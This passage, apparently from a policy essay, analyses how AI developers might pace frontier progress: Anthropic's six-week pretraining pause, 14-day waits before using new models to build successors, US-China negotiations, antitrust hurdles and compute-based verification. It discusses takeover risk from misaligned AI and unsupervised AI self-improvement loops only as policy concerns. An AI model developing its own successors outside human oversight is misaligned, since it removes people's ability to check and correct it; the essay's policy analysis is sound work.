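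The AI Futures Project's forecasters estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says this estimate is probably slightly too low. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the training run may start late but go better.

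*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the same delay "very substantial". He noted that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both judgements can be right, because six weeks may use up a large part of Anthropic's lead while barely changing when somebody builds a dangerous system. The estimate of two or three days also leaves out what the company does with the time. If it fixes a security flaw that could have let spies steal the new model, the delay may be worth far more than that.

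Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help build more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that would set this waiting period at perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, so that AI systems can't develop their own successors in a rapid, unsupervised loop. The forecasters expect waiting periods to achieve more than the training delay, if developers keep to them throughout the rapid advance:

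| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians from very wide ranges. The second row assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland considers generous.

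In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks a 14-day wait for each generation of Claude is absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He had thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50 km/h, but now puts the offer at 85, and he wants the car to stop. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations would follow once self-improvement took off, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

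The training delay is somewhat better evidence than the restricted release of Mythos Preview that a developer can hold back under pressure, because Anthropic's rivals are close behind. It doesn't yet show that other developers will hold back too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that OpenAI also wants to pace frontier development. The evidence that rivals can slow down together would be much stronger if OpenAI or Google also delayed a training run and let outsiders confirm it.

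### Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments are talking about AI safety, but the measures made public so far don't limit the speed of development. In September 2026, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Trump announced "joint guardrails" after meeting Xi in November, but the term could cover almost anything, and Bessent spelled out only one point, which was limited to major military actions.

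The positions of the American and Chinese governments make an agreement to slow down difficult. The Trump administration describes AI as a contest that the United States must win, and the country still restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for AI to remain under human control, but it also opposes attempts to obstruct other countries' AI development. Chinese officials could therefore accept the case for safety and still see an American proposal to slow down as another way to keep China behind.

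A hotline might help indirectly, because both governments could learn from reports of serious accidents that the danger is greater than they thought. Roussel and colleagues consider this change in perception the most important one. The hotline would do little to expose cheating, since it wouldn't reveal how far each side had got with secret models.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes a pacing pattern in which the leader lets the follower catch up before the two slow down together. American policy fits this pattern badly because export controls are meant to keep China from catching up. Amodei wants to negotiate with China and keep the controls. Keeping them may be the best way to preserve time for safety work if talks fail, but it gives China less reason to accept a limit while it is behind.

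Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This plan tries to address the problem of trust, but it requires the leading country to make a major concession before it knows whether the other will respond.

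### What stands in the way

Under antitrust law, an agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly can look like a cartel. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Gan notes that US guidance applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying joint research ventures and standard-setting, weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. That leaves some room for safety standards. But the law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that even the regular meetings under the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns.

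A speed limit passed by Congress would avoid much of this difficulty, because the companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal, but it wouldn't satisfy critics who suspect the leading companies of wanting rules that protect them from competition. Gan suggests separating agreements about the pace of research from agreements about prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

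To verify a slowdown, inspectors first need something they can measure. Amodei would block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. He thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to prevent disputes over which models are safe enough.

Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure danger, but the same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions, so inspectors would also have to see what the chips were running. Evaluators with an employee's access could probably do this inside an American company, and Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. The United States and China seem much less likely to admit each other's inspectors to their best laboratories, because both would worry about spying.

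No Chinese company signed the White House accord, and neither did Mistral. If only American companies slow down, the time they gain can't exceed their lead unless they are willing to fall behind. Suppose they are nine months ahead and halve their speed, while Chinese developers continue as before. After 18 months, the Americans have made nine months' worth of progress and the two sides are level. The slowdown has given them nine extra months, and a gentler one would only spread the same nine months over a longer period.

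The real figure could be somewhat higher, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and might slow down too. It could also be lower if a new competitor appeared as suddenly as Meituan did. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to 12 months and hopes to gain a year or two. Even that target probably requires China's cooperation or stronger measures to hold China back. Lifland thinks safety will take many years of slower development, which makes an international agreement practically unavoidable.

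Two companies that can watch each other perfectly may still fail to agree to slow down if one thinks the risk is much smaller than the other does. In the example with the 5% and 20% limits, a company that put the yearly risk at 3% would race no matter what its rival did. A company that put it at 15% would slow down only if it expected its rival to do the same.

Published estimates differ by more than that, though they don't all measure the same thing. The AI Futures Project's 75% is far above the medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers, and the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100.

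In Gan's model, racing labs would use 50% of their computing power for capability research. Under a common rule, they would use 0.06% if the risk at full speed were 75%, and 0.72% if it were 25%. People who disagree this much about the danger could therefore still agree to slow down a great deal, but companies that consider the risk negligible would have no reason to join them.

Experience can change such beliefs. The Hugging Face break-in helped to change Amodei's, though it caused little economic damage. If it takes a worse accident to convince the remaining sceptics, an agreement might come too late to prevent that accident.
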